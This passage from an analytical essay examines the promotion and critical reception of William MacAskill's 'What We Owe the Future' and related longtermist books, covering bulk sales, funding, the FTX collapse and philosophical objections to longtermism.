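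Publishers and authors use most of these methods for all kinds of books. Unusually, an organised movement supplied both the advance buyers and the free advice. Scott Alexander, in his *Book review*, joked that people write books mainly as an excuse for a public-relations campaign, and that by this standard MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. Alexander had pre-ordered his own copy because the movement's leaders asked everyone to, and had forgotten about it by the time it arrived.

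### August 2022

The American edition came out on 16 August and the British one on 1 September. The *New York Times* had already printed an essay by MacAskill on longtermism, and the *New Yorker* published a long profile of him dated 15 August. *Time* put effective altruism on the cover of its 22 August issue. The *Media* page of MacAskill's website lists six podcasts from that month, including those of Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss, Sam Harris and the economist Tyler Cowen. By 17 August an admiring forum reader had counted ten podcasts and eleven articles. Several YouTube channels released videos about the book, and MacAskill later appeared on the American satirical news programme *The Daily Show*.

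Musk also publicised the book by recommending it on Twitter, where he called it "a close match for my philosophy". His endorsement reached far more people than any review could. He was already worried about existential risk before the book came out, as he had been before *Superintelligence*.

The campaign's message was simpler than the book's. In an essay that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat ran in English, MacAskill wrote that his biggest doubt about longtermism had been practical, because he could not see what anyone could do for future generations. He answered that new technology was creating threats and opportunities that made the near future a critical moment. The essay was too short to cover the harder philosophy, such as whether it is good to create happy people.

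On launch day the book was number 52 on Amazon's bestseller list. Forum readers hoped to push it past *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, at number 21. MacAskill called the success surprising and said that Swedish, Dutch and Korean editions were on the way.

### Seventh place, with a dagger

*What We Owe the Future* entered the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list at number seven, with a dagger to show that some shops had reported bulk orders. The newspaper does not say how many copies such orders involved or how much they affected a book's position. A dagger is not evidence of cheating, because companies buy books in bulk for staff and organisers of talks buy them for audiences.

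Forum readers noticed the dagger at once. One wrote that it gave reason to suspect bulk buying "to game the rating system", but added that he did not believe anything nefarious had happened. A member of MacAskill's team replied that the large orders came from the organisers of a couple of events where MacAskill was speaking, who had bought copies for everyone attending, and from several university groups, which had ordered copies in early summer for their autumn reading groups. The team had encouraged early sales so that the publisher would print enough books. The team member said these purchases were a minority of overall sales.

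Another reader pointed out that "a minority" could mean 49 per cent or 1 per cent, and asked which it was. The published discussion contains no answer. In a separate comment, a reader doubted that bulk buying by affiliated groups was the only way to prevent a shortage, and asked whether central organisations linked to MacAskill had repeatedly urged student groups to buy the book.

These large orders make it harder to claim that the campaign depended on organic sales, though they did help persuade the publisher to print more copies. Seventh place on the bestseller list is good evidence of a well-organised launch but weaker evidence of public demand, because without the missing percentage nobody outside the team can tell whether the book would have reached the list on individual purchases alone.

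### What the campaign cost

Émile Torres reported that MacAskill had hired several public-relations firms and paid one of them $12,000 a month. An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the matter also told Torres that MacAskill's team had "floated" a $10 million ceiling for the whole promotional budget. Torres wrote that part of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of effective altruism.

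The monthly fee is plausible, but it is much harder to believe that anyone spent $10 million. One sceptic calculated that at $12,000 a month, MacAskill would have had to hire nearly 140 firms for six months to spend that much. The calculation does not settle the matter, because advertising or free copies could use up far more money than publicists do. But a ceiling mentioned in a discussion may be many times the final budget, and in another article Torres left out that the figure was a ceiling and wrote of a promotional budget of "roughly $10 million". People then repeated on the forum that the campaign had cost millions. One of them admitted that he could find no source other than Torres and told readers to disregard his comment.

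According to grant records, Open Philanthropy gave $75,617 to the American arm of the charity Effective Ventures and $37,128 to its British arm to reimburse student groups that bought the book. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the foundation that distributes much of Moskovitz's money. It also granted $80,500 for an essay contest on the book, which covered prizes, judges, marketing and more copies. The foundation had supported three earlier books on related subjects. It paid to promote *The Precipice*, paid a publicity firm to promote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and contracted with the writer Brian Christian to promote *The Alignment Problem*.

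| Book | Open Philanthropy's grants | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | $17,000 | Publicity firm |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | $38,350 | Promotion |
| *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | $60,859 | Promotion |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | $112,745 | Copies for student groups |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | $80,500 | Essay contest |

The two kinds of grant for MacAskill's book add up to $193,245, about five times what the foundation gave to promote Ord's and about 2 per cent of the disputed $10 million. This is a minimum for the total spent on publicity, because the publisher, other donors or MacAskill himself may have paid for more, including the firm Torres mentioned. At the American list price of $30, the money for student groups would buy about 3,750 copies, but it is unclear how many of those counted towards first-week sales. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures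 Foundation USA* dates the larger grant to March 2023, seven months after the launch, but a reimbursement can arrive long after the purchase.

### Was the definition a marketing decision?

In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) also argued that MacAskill had put the weak form of longtermism in his book to win over the public, most of whom would reject the strong form. Torres saw this as part of a longer history of concern for image. Early members of the movement had chosen the name "effective altruism" by vote over alternatives such as "Effective Utilitarian Community". MacAskill's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, had at first promoted "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate more, partly because it attracted the press. MacAskill later thought that promoting it so prominently might have been a mistake.

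The main evidence is a July 2019 forum post in which MacAskill discussed what "longtermism" should mean. In 2017 he had proposed defining it as the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most. He now preferred a weaker definition and gave two main reasons. The weaker view appealed to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, whereas even supporters of the strong version found it unintuitive. And if the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted on it, longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted.

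Torres was therefore right that public appeal influenced the choice, since MacAskill had said so himself. But MacAskill gave other reasons in the same post. Environmentalists claim that protecting nature is important, not that it is always the most important thing, and feminists make a similar claim about women's rights. The only ideologies he could think of that put one thing above everything else were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to copy. He also worried that without an agreed definition, people would take the word to mean the most extreme version, the way many had confused effective altruism with utilitarianism.

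MacAskill's replies to comments are better evidence of his motive, because they show how he responded when readers suggested a still weaker definition. The 2019 draft said that people in the future matter just as much as people today. Several readers asked him to soften this, and one of them knew effective altruists who gave future generations no weight at all. MacAskill refused. He said that economists often discount future wellbeing by about 1.5 per cent a year simply because it is in the future. At that rate, a death in 500 years counts about one 1,700th as much as a death today, so effects beyond a few centuries hardly matter, and he wanted a definition that ruled this out.

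MacAskill wanted the definition to be at least as strong as his own convictions, but he also considered its popular appeal. He admitted that he would be most inclined to change his mind if a weaker version would "capture a lot more people". He and his colleague Aron Vallinder had surveyed the public and found wide agreement that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. Another commenter warned that the wording of the survey question encouraged agreement, because few people like to say that some human beings matter less than others.

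By November 2021 MacAskill had settled on the weak definition of longtermism for the book. Torres objects that the book concealed what MacAskill believed, because he had called the strong form "probably right". But anyone who accepts strong longtermism must also accept the weak form, so a person can be fairly confident of the first and very confident of the second. MacAskill did not deceive anyone by defending the weak form in the book, particularly as he had defended the strong form in a published paper.

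Torres makes a stronger case about what the book leaves out. Greaves and MacAskill had estimated in 2021 that 10^45 digital people, conscious minds running on computers, might one day live in the Milky Way. The largest numbers in the argument for strong longtermism come from estimates like this one, yet *What We Owe the Future* hardly mentions digital people. When a Reddit user asked whether the book covered the subject, MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss it but ran out of space. Torres guessed that he feared the idea would sound too strange. Some of MacAskill's other remarks fit that guess, such as his comment on launch day that he would have been more willing to engage in speculative arguments in a book for effective altruists.

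MacAskill simplified his case for general readers, as trade books usually do, but he probably wasn't only trying to please them. He spent a chapter on population ethics and was willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, one of the least popular conclusions of his case.

### The collapse of FTX

At the launch, a forum reader asked what the team would do about hostile coverage. MacAskill said that some critics deserved an answer, but that it was often best to ignore those who clearly misrepresented the movement. The reader asked who would find the misrepresentation clear, and warned that many people would take silence as an admission. MacAskill was also unsure whether he spoke for himself or for the movement. He disliked the idea of representing effective altruism, but expected more people to see him as its representative after the magazine profiles.

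FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 87 days after the book's American launch. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' money to cover losses at his own trading firm. MacAskill had known him since 2012, when he encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to earn to give. In 2022 MacAskill also advised the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried had set up to pay for longtermist projects.

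The connection made the book's publicity look different. The philosopher Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, called the summer's coverage the movement's "coming out party" and described how the public mood changed in November. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* lists the Future Fund's commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (MacAskill's main organisation), $15 million to Longview Philanthropy (which he advised), and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other organisations linked to him. Journalists began to ask whether longtermists had flattered rich donors in return for money. Earlier that year, in the spring, a forum reader had suggested giving people who bought more than 25 copies the chance to win a trip to FTX's campus for dinner with MacAskill and Bankman-Fried. Nothing suggests that the team took up the idea.

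Vice's *OK WTF Is Longtermism* reported that every member of the Future Fund's team resigned, including MacAskill. He condemned the fraud and pointed to passages in his own book that warn against doing harm for the sake of good consequences. Philosophers debated this under Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022). MacAskill had not written the passages afterwards to excuse himself, but they are not evidence of whether Bankman-Fried took them seriously.

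Torres (2022) went further in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, arguing that the philosophy itself could justify fraud. If the future might contain 10^58 people, as Bostrom had estimated, almost any crime that slightly improves their chances could look worthwhile. Bankman-Fried had told the *New Yorker* that he was committed to longtermism and had never been interested in helping the global poor. MacAskill later answered in an interview with Sam Harris that someone who wanted to save lives today could use the same reasoning to excuse theft, so longtermism was not to blame. He is right that any cause can tempt people to think the end justifies the means, but the temptation is stronger when the stakes are larger, and no cause claims larger stakes than strong longtermism.

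Neither side has direct evidence of what Bankman-Fried was thinking when he took the money. MacAskill came to think that cost-benefit calculation explains few frauds, since most fraudsters never admit to themselves that they are committing fraud. In March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $11 billion, according to an update to Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*.

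The scandal also left the movement without its best-known spokesman. MacAskill had become the public face of longtermism in August, but three months later interviewers mostly wanted to ask him about FTX. He said little in public for more than a year, and later explained that he had been limited in what he could say. He left the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The campaign had centred on him, and there was no obvious replacement when his reputation suffered.

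### The 2025 campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The next large campaign had a much blunter message. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods, every human will die. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, but Yudkowsky and Soares gave no such odds because they regard human extinction as close to certain unless governments stop the work.

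They argue that developers do not design a modern AI system line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Evolution shaped humans in a similar way, by rewarding those who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence might likewise pursue things its makers never intended, with the results Bostrom had described. The authors want an international treaty that bans its development, with military force as the last resort against countries that break it.

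MIRI repeated much of the 2022 strategy. In the spring, the authors asked supporters to pre-order, for the reasons MacAskill had given, and by late summer they had around 5,000 orders. An observer reported that they would need about 20,000 more to reach first place on the bestseller list. MIRI collected endorsements from well outside its own circle, including from the actor Stephen Fry and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. It put up billboards, and supporters bought copies for events where Soares answered questions and signed books. The campaign also asked more of readers than MacAskill's general suggestions about careers, donations and political activism, inviting people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others did the same.

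The book entered the top ten of the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list, much as MacAskill's had. Again, the rank doesn't show how many buyers were existing supporters rather than members of the public. A writer who had published an earlier book on AI risk guessed that the movement's reading groups and institutions could account for 6,000 to 8,000 copies. He worried that the campaign would sell the book without leaving readers better informed.

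Critics disagreed sharply about the 2025 book from its first week. The *Guardian*'s reviewer took the warning seriously and praised its clarity. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, and the science writer Adam Becker found little evidence for its predictions in his *Atlantic* review. The *New Scientist* reviewer called superintelligence a distraction from more immediate problems. MacAskill's campaign received mostly friendly coverage for nearly three months before the scandal, but journalists had little choice except to agree or disagree with the title of the later book.

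MacAskill was among those who disagreed. He found the book disappointing and thought its comparison with evolution proved too little, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many situations and correct it before release. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Bostrom's point that tests may not reveal the danger, and add that developers would have only one chance to get the real system right.

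## What did reviewers and critics say about the two books?

Most reviewers agreed that Ord and MacAskill explained difficult ideas clearly. Reviewers disagreed far more about the moral theory behind the books. MacAskill received most of the criticism because his campaign had brought longtermism to people who had never heard of it.

The reviewer for The New York Review of Books admired *The Precipice* and Ord himself, who had pledged to live on £18,000 a year and signed over his advance and royalties to charities that protect the long-term future. But the reviewer thought Ord had not fully explained why people alive now should care whether humanity disappears, or how much they should sacrifice to prevent it. The philosopher Theron Pummer found the book hard to put down and considered it the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on the subject, but he disagreed with Ord's view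 that most moral questions can wait until humanity is safe.

Opinions of *What We Owe the Future* varied more widely. Oliver Burkeman, in the *Guardian*, called it the most inspiring book on ethical living he had ever read. The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* described it as a "sobering treatise". *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, drew attention to MacAskill's rejection of zero growth. MacAskill compares civilisation to a climber on a cliff, who will tire and fall if he stops but will be safe at the top. The philosopher Krister Bykvist thought MacAskill had made a good case for longtermism but had left out some important subjects.

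Other reviewers were less enthusiastic. Baggini, in *Save the children's children*, wanted MacAskill to balance his audacity with more modesty about how much people can know and plan. The New Republic's reviewer, in *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, saw a mixture of utopianism and "wild-eyed techno-optimism". The journalist Kelsey Piper, who knew the movement well, called MacAskill's views eccentric even by its standards, so readers who took the book as a statement of what all longtermists think were partly mistaken.

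### Does it matter how many people live?

MacAskill's most disputed claim is that creating happy people makes the world better. Bykvist points out that this does not follow from the premise that future people count. Someone can care a great deal about the people who will exist anyway, and try to improve their lives, without thinking it a loss if other people never exist. When people talk about helping the needy or respecting rights, they mean making things better for somebody, or at least not worse. A person who is never born is not worse off, so Bykvist thinks MacAskill is asking readers to revise common-sense morality significantly.

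The best-known case against MacAskill's claim is *The New Moral Mathematics*, published in the Boston Review by Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It defends the intuition of neutrality. If Setiya is right, the trillions of possible future people do not make extinction incomparably worse than other disasters. According to City Journal, he thinks it natural to regard the death of 99 per cent of humanity as almost as bad as extinction, a judgement Derek Parfit rejected.

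People can be neutral about how many lives there are and still care whether humanity goes extinct. Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, quotes an alternative view that people should care about "the continuation of the human story", whatever the number of lives. On that view, extinction would be terrible because humanity has unfinished business, such as injustices to put right and things it has yet to understand, but a smaller population that lasted as long and did as well would be no worse than a larger one.

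*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* describes a world of 100 people, each with a happiness of 100. Making everyone twice as happy would double the total happiness, and so would adding 100 equally happy people. On the total view, to which MacAskill is drawn, these are equally good, although only the first improves anybody's life. MacAskill says that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". Critics still quote this part of the book most often. A passage reproduced in *What do we owe the future, really?* (2026) praises MacAskill's concern for the climate and ecosystems but criticises him for also wanting as many people as possible to come after us.

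Scott Alexander's *Book review* rejects the reasoning that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion without identifying a mistake in it. He compares arguments in population ethics to a mugging, in which a philosopher gets you to accept something harmless and then leads you step by step to something awful. Alexander says he would refuse the first step and keep the five billion very happy people of World A. He would consider it bad to create miserable people, and neutral or slightly bad to create people who are happy but below average. He would change these rules if a philosopher proved that they also lead to something terrible.

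The obvious objection is that refusing the first step means turning down five billion good lives that would make nobody worse off. Alexander admits this is awkward and accepts it. His refusal is more reasonable than it sounds, because when every step looks plausible but the conclusion looks false, it is sensible to suspect that one of the steps is wrong before knowing which. But someone who reasons this way has no general rule to offer a government deciding, for example, whether to encourage larger families.

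MacAskill has answered this objection only by accepting the conclusion. Hyde (2023) notes that philosophers have usually tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping the intuitions that lead to it, but that MacAskill signed the public statement saying that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the conclusion. Hyde thinks longtermism leads to absurdity if followed consistently. Bykvist is more sympathetic because every alternative to the total view also has serious problems, but he says one chapter was too short to show this to newcomers. He cites Setiya as a professional philosopher whom MacAskill failed to convince.

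Neutrality weakens MacAskill's case for preventing extinction much more than his case for improving values, because people who think it makes no difference how many humans there are can still want those who do live to be free rather than enslaved.

The objection is weaker against Ord because he also argues from the deaths of people now alive and the debt owed to past generations. But Pummer describes a harder problem for him. Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, and on this view the happy ones cannot make up for them, so a painless end to humanity could be better than its survival.

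Ord had already answered this in his notes. He thinks that our descendants might one day relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. He also recommends keeping options open, because humanity can still decide later that extinction would be better but cannot undo extinction. Pummer replies to the second point that survivors may lose that choice, because a permanent dystopia could trap them in misery. He concludes that moral theories agree more widely about preventing dystopia than about preventing extinction, so deciding which of the two matters more is among the tasks that can least wait for Ord's Long Reflection.

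### What about people alive now?

The columnist Christine Emba wrote in the *Washington Post* that longtermism is compelling at first but worrying in practice. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, develops her complaint. They imagine governments spending a quarter of all human resources on defence against asteroids and conscripting universities and factories for the work. This would be absurd, though spending nothing would also be foolish. MacAskill's principles do not settle how much to spend between these extremes, who should make the sacrifice, or who should decide. Money spent preparing for a future pandemic cannot also treat people who are ill today, and the benefit to today's patients is much more certain.

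Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, had similar worries. In a passage that Torres quotes, he warned that viewing present problems in terms of existential risk "can shrink those problems to almost nothing" while justifying nearly anything that helps humanity survive. Singer also doubted that the present is a uniquely important time. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, he proposed helping people escape poverty and get an education instead. He argued that this would do good even if the present is not a turning point in history, and that if it is, such help is as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome. But he doesn't show that education is as good at preventing an engineered pandemic as, for example, safer laboratories are.

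MacAskill allows people to put their contemporaries first and asks only that the future get far more attention than it does now. This answers the charge that he wants to abandon the poor, but it leaves open how much attention is enough. Bykvist notes that common-sense morality allows people to favour those near to them and doesn't require heroic sacrifices for strangers, so it is unclear how much MacAskill could ask of people before he contradicted it.

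Alexander wished that MacAskill had been less agreeable. He compared the critics to someone who tells an abolitionist that it is insensitive to worry about black people while white people are suffering. That complaint makes sense only if white people matter more, which is what is in dispute. The comparison works for future people who will exist in any case, but it is weaker for those whose existence depends on what we do, because enslaved people already existed and could be wronged.

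Alexander also replied, more practically, that most projects to prevent pandemics or nuclear war aim at the next ten to thirty years, so they also protect people now alive. He cited a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052 and said that anyone under about fifty therefore has selfish reasons to want it to be safe. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed and argued that some decisions about charity do depend on longtermism. If Alexander is right, his reply partly undermines MacAskill as well as his critics. Alexander finished the book unsure which everyday questions longtermists would answer differently from everyone else.

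### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of making possible MacAskill's future of 50 quadrillion people, and each possible life counts fully, its expected benefit is 50 million lives. A person who always chooses the largest expected benefit would then prefer this project, which will almost certainly achieve nothing, to one that is certain to save a million people today. With Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^45 digital people, even a chance of one in 10^30 would have an expected benefit of 10^15 lives.

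Philosophers compare this with Pascal's wager, in which the chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every earthly concern. Pummer gave readers of *The Precipice* a choice between saving 100 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's long-term potential. He adds that giving up expected value does not easily avoid the problem, because several modest-looking principles about risk lead to the same result.

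Neither book openly depends on chances this small. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, and a programme that cut the risk of extinction this century by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected eight million of the people already alive. People can approve of that without counting future generations. Alexander thinks MacAskill also has in mind a chance of affecting the far future that is closer to 1 per cent than to one in a hundred million. The critic can reply that an individual reader's donation changes the risk by far less than a whole programme does, but the same is true of a vote or a tax payment, which most people don't regard as a gamble.

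The same problem arises when the two authors have to say how much to spend. The New York Review of Books starts from Ord's simple model, in which the risk stays at one in six per century. Permanently halving that risk would gain humanity six more centuries, halving it again would gain 12, and a third halving would gain 24. Each halving is worth twice as much as the last, so in the reviewer's words "the more we sacrifice, the more we become obliged to sacrifice".

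The model overstates the demand if each halving costs far more than the last, which is likely because people would try the cheapest measures first. Ord's practical proposal is also modest. He suggests that the world spend at least as much on humanity's survival as it does on ice cream. But the reviewer is right that Ord's reasoning gives no point at which to stop.

MacAskill says that people may favour their families, that they should not violate rights for the sake of a better outcome, and that nobody has a duty to have children. Bykvist doubts that these limits would hold, because MacAskill also recommends that people who are unsure which moral theory is right weigh each theory's verdict by how likely they think the theory is and by how much is at stake.

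Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure of common sense, on which she should save 1,000 people now, and 10 per cent sure of a theory that counts every future life. The project with a one-in-a-billion chance is worth nothing on the first theory and 50 million lives on the second, or five million after weighting by her confidence. Saving people now is worth 1,000 lives on both. The project therefore comes out 5,000 times better, even though she thinks the theory that favours it is probably false. Weak longtermism doesn't rest on tiny probabilities, but MacAskill's way of handling moral uncertainty gives them great weight.

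### Did MacAskill soften his argument to sell it?

In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali asked "Should philosophers be salespeople?" Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, had served on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was not opposed to effective altruism's earlier work. He and Manuali thought MacAskill was either hiding a radical view that few readers would accept, if he believed in strong longtermism, or telling people what they already thought, if he believed only in the weak form, since climate activists, economists and ordinary parents all take future people seriously.

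Reich and Manuali gave an example of what the book leaves out. In a 2019 draft of their paper on strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people choosing between actions could often ignore the effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except as tie-breakers. They later removed the passage. MacAskill told a reporter that he and Greaves feared it would mislead readers, but Reich and Manuali concluded that the reasons were not philosophical. Reich and Manuali also relied on MacAskill's 2019 forum post about the definition of longtermism, which shows that public appeal was one of several reasons for choosing the weak form.

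Reich and Manuali's criticism is more convincing about the book's practical advice than about its philosophy. Someone who has never heard of longtermism can support pandemic preparation, and Bykvist notes that the Swedish constitution already requires public institutions to promote a good environment for "present and future generations". But MacAskill is open about some ideas that readers might dislike. He names strong longtermism in an appendix and devotes a chapter to the value of creating more people, an idea that few climate activists would share.

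The charge applies mainly to MacAskill. Ord offered several independent moral arguments for the same conclusion, rather than a weaker version of a theory he had defended elsewhere, though Torres accuses him of choosing his one-in-six figure for effect. Reich and Manuali do not think longtermist theory has been useful, but they credit MacAskill with drawing attention to AI safety and the risk of extinction, which they consider a useful service.

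### Politics and ideology

Torres had attacked the longtermist movement before MacAskill's book came out. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres traced the movement's ideas to Nick Bostrom, noted the large donations to his institute at Oxford, and described billionaires buying bunkers and land where they could survive a disaster. Torres mainly argued that longtermists care about fulfilling humanity's potential in space, and that people in power who believed this could use it to excuse terrible harm to those alive now.

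Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, defended longtermism in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*. She thought Torres had misrepresented the view, which is only that the long-term future should be a key priority. Torres answered in *A harmful idea* by reprinting her whole essay with objections inserted, and claimed that she had got almost everything wrong. MacAskill told the American broadcaster NPR that Torres was attacking a straw man. He has a good case about his book, because he rules out harming people for the greater good in it. But Torres was also describing the logic of strong longtermism, which MacAskill has defended in academic work.

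In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary criticizes the method of both books. Ord and MacAskill try to compare outcomes from an impartial point of view. Crary argues that nobody can recognize injustice this way, because understanding why an oppressed group suffers requires knowing the history of the institutions that keep it poor or powerless. She says that someone who measures only wellbeing will choose single, countable improvements and leave those institutions alone, which suits the movement's wealthy donors. In her view, the puzzles of population ethics arise only for people who insist on this kind of measurement.

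Crary also sees a racist strain in longtermism. Her evidence includes a young longtermist who once argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future, because people there are more innovative and productive. Neither Ord nor MacAskill makes that argument in his book, but it illustrates what she fears, since someone who judges a life partly by its long-run effects may value the lives of the rich more highly.

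MacAskill's chapter on slavery is the best reply to the claim that longtermists can't see the value of movements for justice. He credits abolitionists with one of the greatest improvements in history and recommends political activism to his readers. But Bykvist's review, though favorable, supports part of Crary's criticism. He found no discussion of justice between generations, although the word "owe" in the title suggests one, and little about the legal and economic reforms needed to prevent climate change or an AI takeover. He suggested an ombudsman for future generations, like the existing one for children, or a compulsory assessment of how important laws would affect future generations. MacAskill told him he planned to add material on justice to the book's website.

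Kaspersen and Wallach suspect the donors more than the philosophers. In their Carnegie Council essay, they imagine a billionaire who has invested in a dangerous technology and fears regulation of the harm it does today. Such a person might fund research on distant catastrophes to draw public attention away from that harm. They observe that the people enthusiastically building advanced AI also provide much of the money for institutes that study its existential risks. This shows a conflict of interest, but they cite no donor who gave in order to distract the public. After FTX collapsed, critics could point to a real billionaire. The essay *What We Owe the Past* treats the affair as an embarrassment for a man who had staked his career on concern for all of humanity.

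### Climate change and recovery

Critics of both books objected that Ord and MacAskill treat climate change as less urgent because it probably won't kill everyone. Crary calls it a distortion to ask whether warming will cause extinction or "only" kill billions. Resurgence's *A shaky moral framework* says that because floods, droughts and extreme heat are already here, climate activists have moved on from protecting future generations and now pay more attention to the economic systems behind these disasters. The New York Review of Books said more neutrally that Ord's way of thinking implies relatively less concern about warming, which is already happening, and more about rogue AI, which may never exist.

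Ord did consider the evidence on climate. He based his view that the oceans would probably not boil away on past periods when the air held much more carbon dioxide, and he thought even 20°C of warming would leave enough land, water and food for some people to survive. His low figure is reasonable as an estimate of only the risk of existential catastrophe, though other critics think it is still too high. But Crary has the stronger argument on whether people should rank problems by that risk alone, because a disaster that kills hundreds of millions deserves urgent attention however many survive it.

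MacAskill's treatment of climate change drew more anger because he sounded more confident. He wrote that even with fifteen degrees of warming, the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Crary found his "best guess" about survival chillingly casual and thought he used climate science selectively. Torres later asked scientists about the crop claim and reported that they rejected it. Fifteen degrees is far beyond the likely range in current forecasts, so an error here would hardly change the probability of extinction, but it does give readers a reason to check his other claims.

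*What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review by a writer with postgraduate training in public health, questions MacAskill's expertise more broadly. It objects that he credited longtermists with foresight about pandemics, although specialists had warned of them some three decades earlier. The reviewer also showed MacAskill's claims on climate policy and nuclear non-proliferation to specialists, who found them similarly deficient.

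The New Republic's reviewer complained that MacAskill treats climate change and even nuclear war as setbacks on the way to a glorious future. MacAskill's optimism about recovery rests partly on Hiroshima, where, as Alexander quotes, 30 per cent of homes had electricity again within two weeks of the bombing. This is good evidence that people can rebuild a city quickly, but weak evidence about recovery from a worldwide collapse, because the rest of Japan could supply Hiroshima with engineers, food and equipment.

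Ord is also hopeful about recovery, and his evidence fits the question better. Civilisations have arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would have domesticated crops and scrap iron that early farmers lacked. Ord expects old mines to make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century, but MacAskill worries that too little remains near the surface. MacAskill also describes the shift to clean energy as a model of how to help the long-term future, so critics would be wrong to conclude that he would let the world warm.

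### *More Everything Forever*

The science writer Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, also criticized the physics behind longtermism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He discusses MacAskill and Ord's movement alongside Ray Kurzweil's predictions about AI, Jeff Bezos's plans for space colonies and Elon Musk's hopes for Mars. He thinks they all believe technology will solve every important problem, and that this belief gives rich men a moral excuse to pursue growth and power.

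Becker argues that much of this future is physically implausible. Mars has poisonous soil, too little air and dangerous radiation, and he points out that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Martin Rees, who takes existential risk seriously, has also called mass emigration to Mars a delusion. Becker's other main objection is that grand visions of the future distract from climate change and inequality, which people can do something about now.

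Becker's argument about space weakens some longtermist claims more than others. MacAskill's figure of 50 quadrillion future people assumes that humanity stays on Earth, so the argument doesn't affect it. Ord's final chapter, in which our descendants settle the galaxy, and the estimate of 10^45 digital people depend much more on space travel. A strong longtermist could answer that even a 1 per cent chance that Becker is wrong about settling the galaxy leaves an expected 10^43 people. Physics alone can't defeat an argument that multiplies a vast number by any chance above zero, so a critic has to explain why very small probabilities should count for less than that multiplication implies.

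## How have optimistic books answered warnings of catastrophe?

Adam Becker and other critics of longtermism mostly attacked its moral theory or its hopes for space. Other authors agree that humanity's survival matters but think writers such as Martin Rees exaggerate the danger. Their books make three claims that are easily confused: past predictions of disaster failed, life has been improving on most measures, and alarm does harm because frightened people make bad decisions or give up. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first two could be true even if a catastrophe were about to happen.

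### Simon and Ridley on scarcity and ideas

Isaac Asimov had counted overpopulation and dwindling resources among the nearest threats to civilisation. The American economist Julian Simon answered that fear in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that nobody knows how much of a mineral the Earth holds, because people look for resources only when they need them. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds new ore, recycles old wire or invents a substitute. In a passage quoted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, Simon denied that nature was "limitlessly bountiful" and put his trust in future knowledge and enterprise. He called human imagination the ultimate resource, so he expected a larger population to solve more problems than it caused, provided people were free. He wrote that the world suffers from "a lack of political and economic freedom"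 (quoted in Bradley, 2014, *Julian Simon on the ‘Ultimate Resource’ (human ingenuity, the cascading resource)*).

In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famines, that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over ten years. All five fell, although the world's population grew by about 800 million, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576. Winning made Simon better known, and he restated his case in *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996). But he was also lucky, because when the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the same bet on every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, they found that Ehrlich would have won about 61 per cent of the time.

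Simon's mechanism works because prices rise as a resource becomes scarce. Copper gets more expensive long before the last mine closes, so a society has time to respond, and to try again if it responds badly. An engineered virus has no price that rises with the danger, and there is no second attempt after extinction. In his chapter *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, Simon asked whether we can be sure that technology will advance, but he was worried about running out of materials, not about harm from the technology itself.

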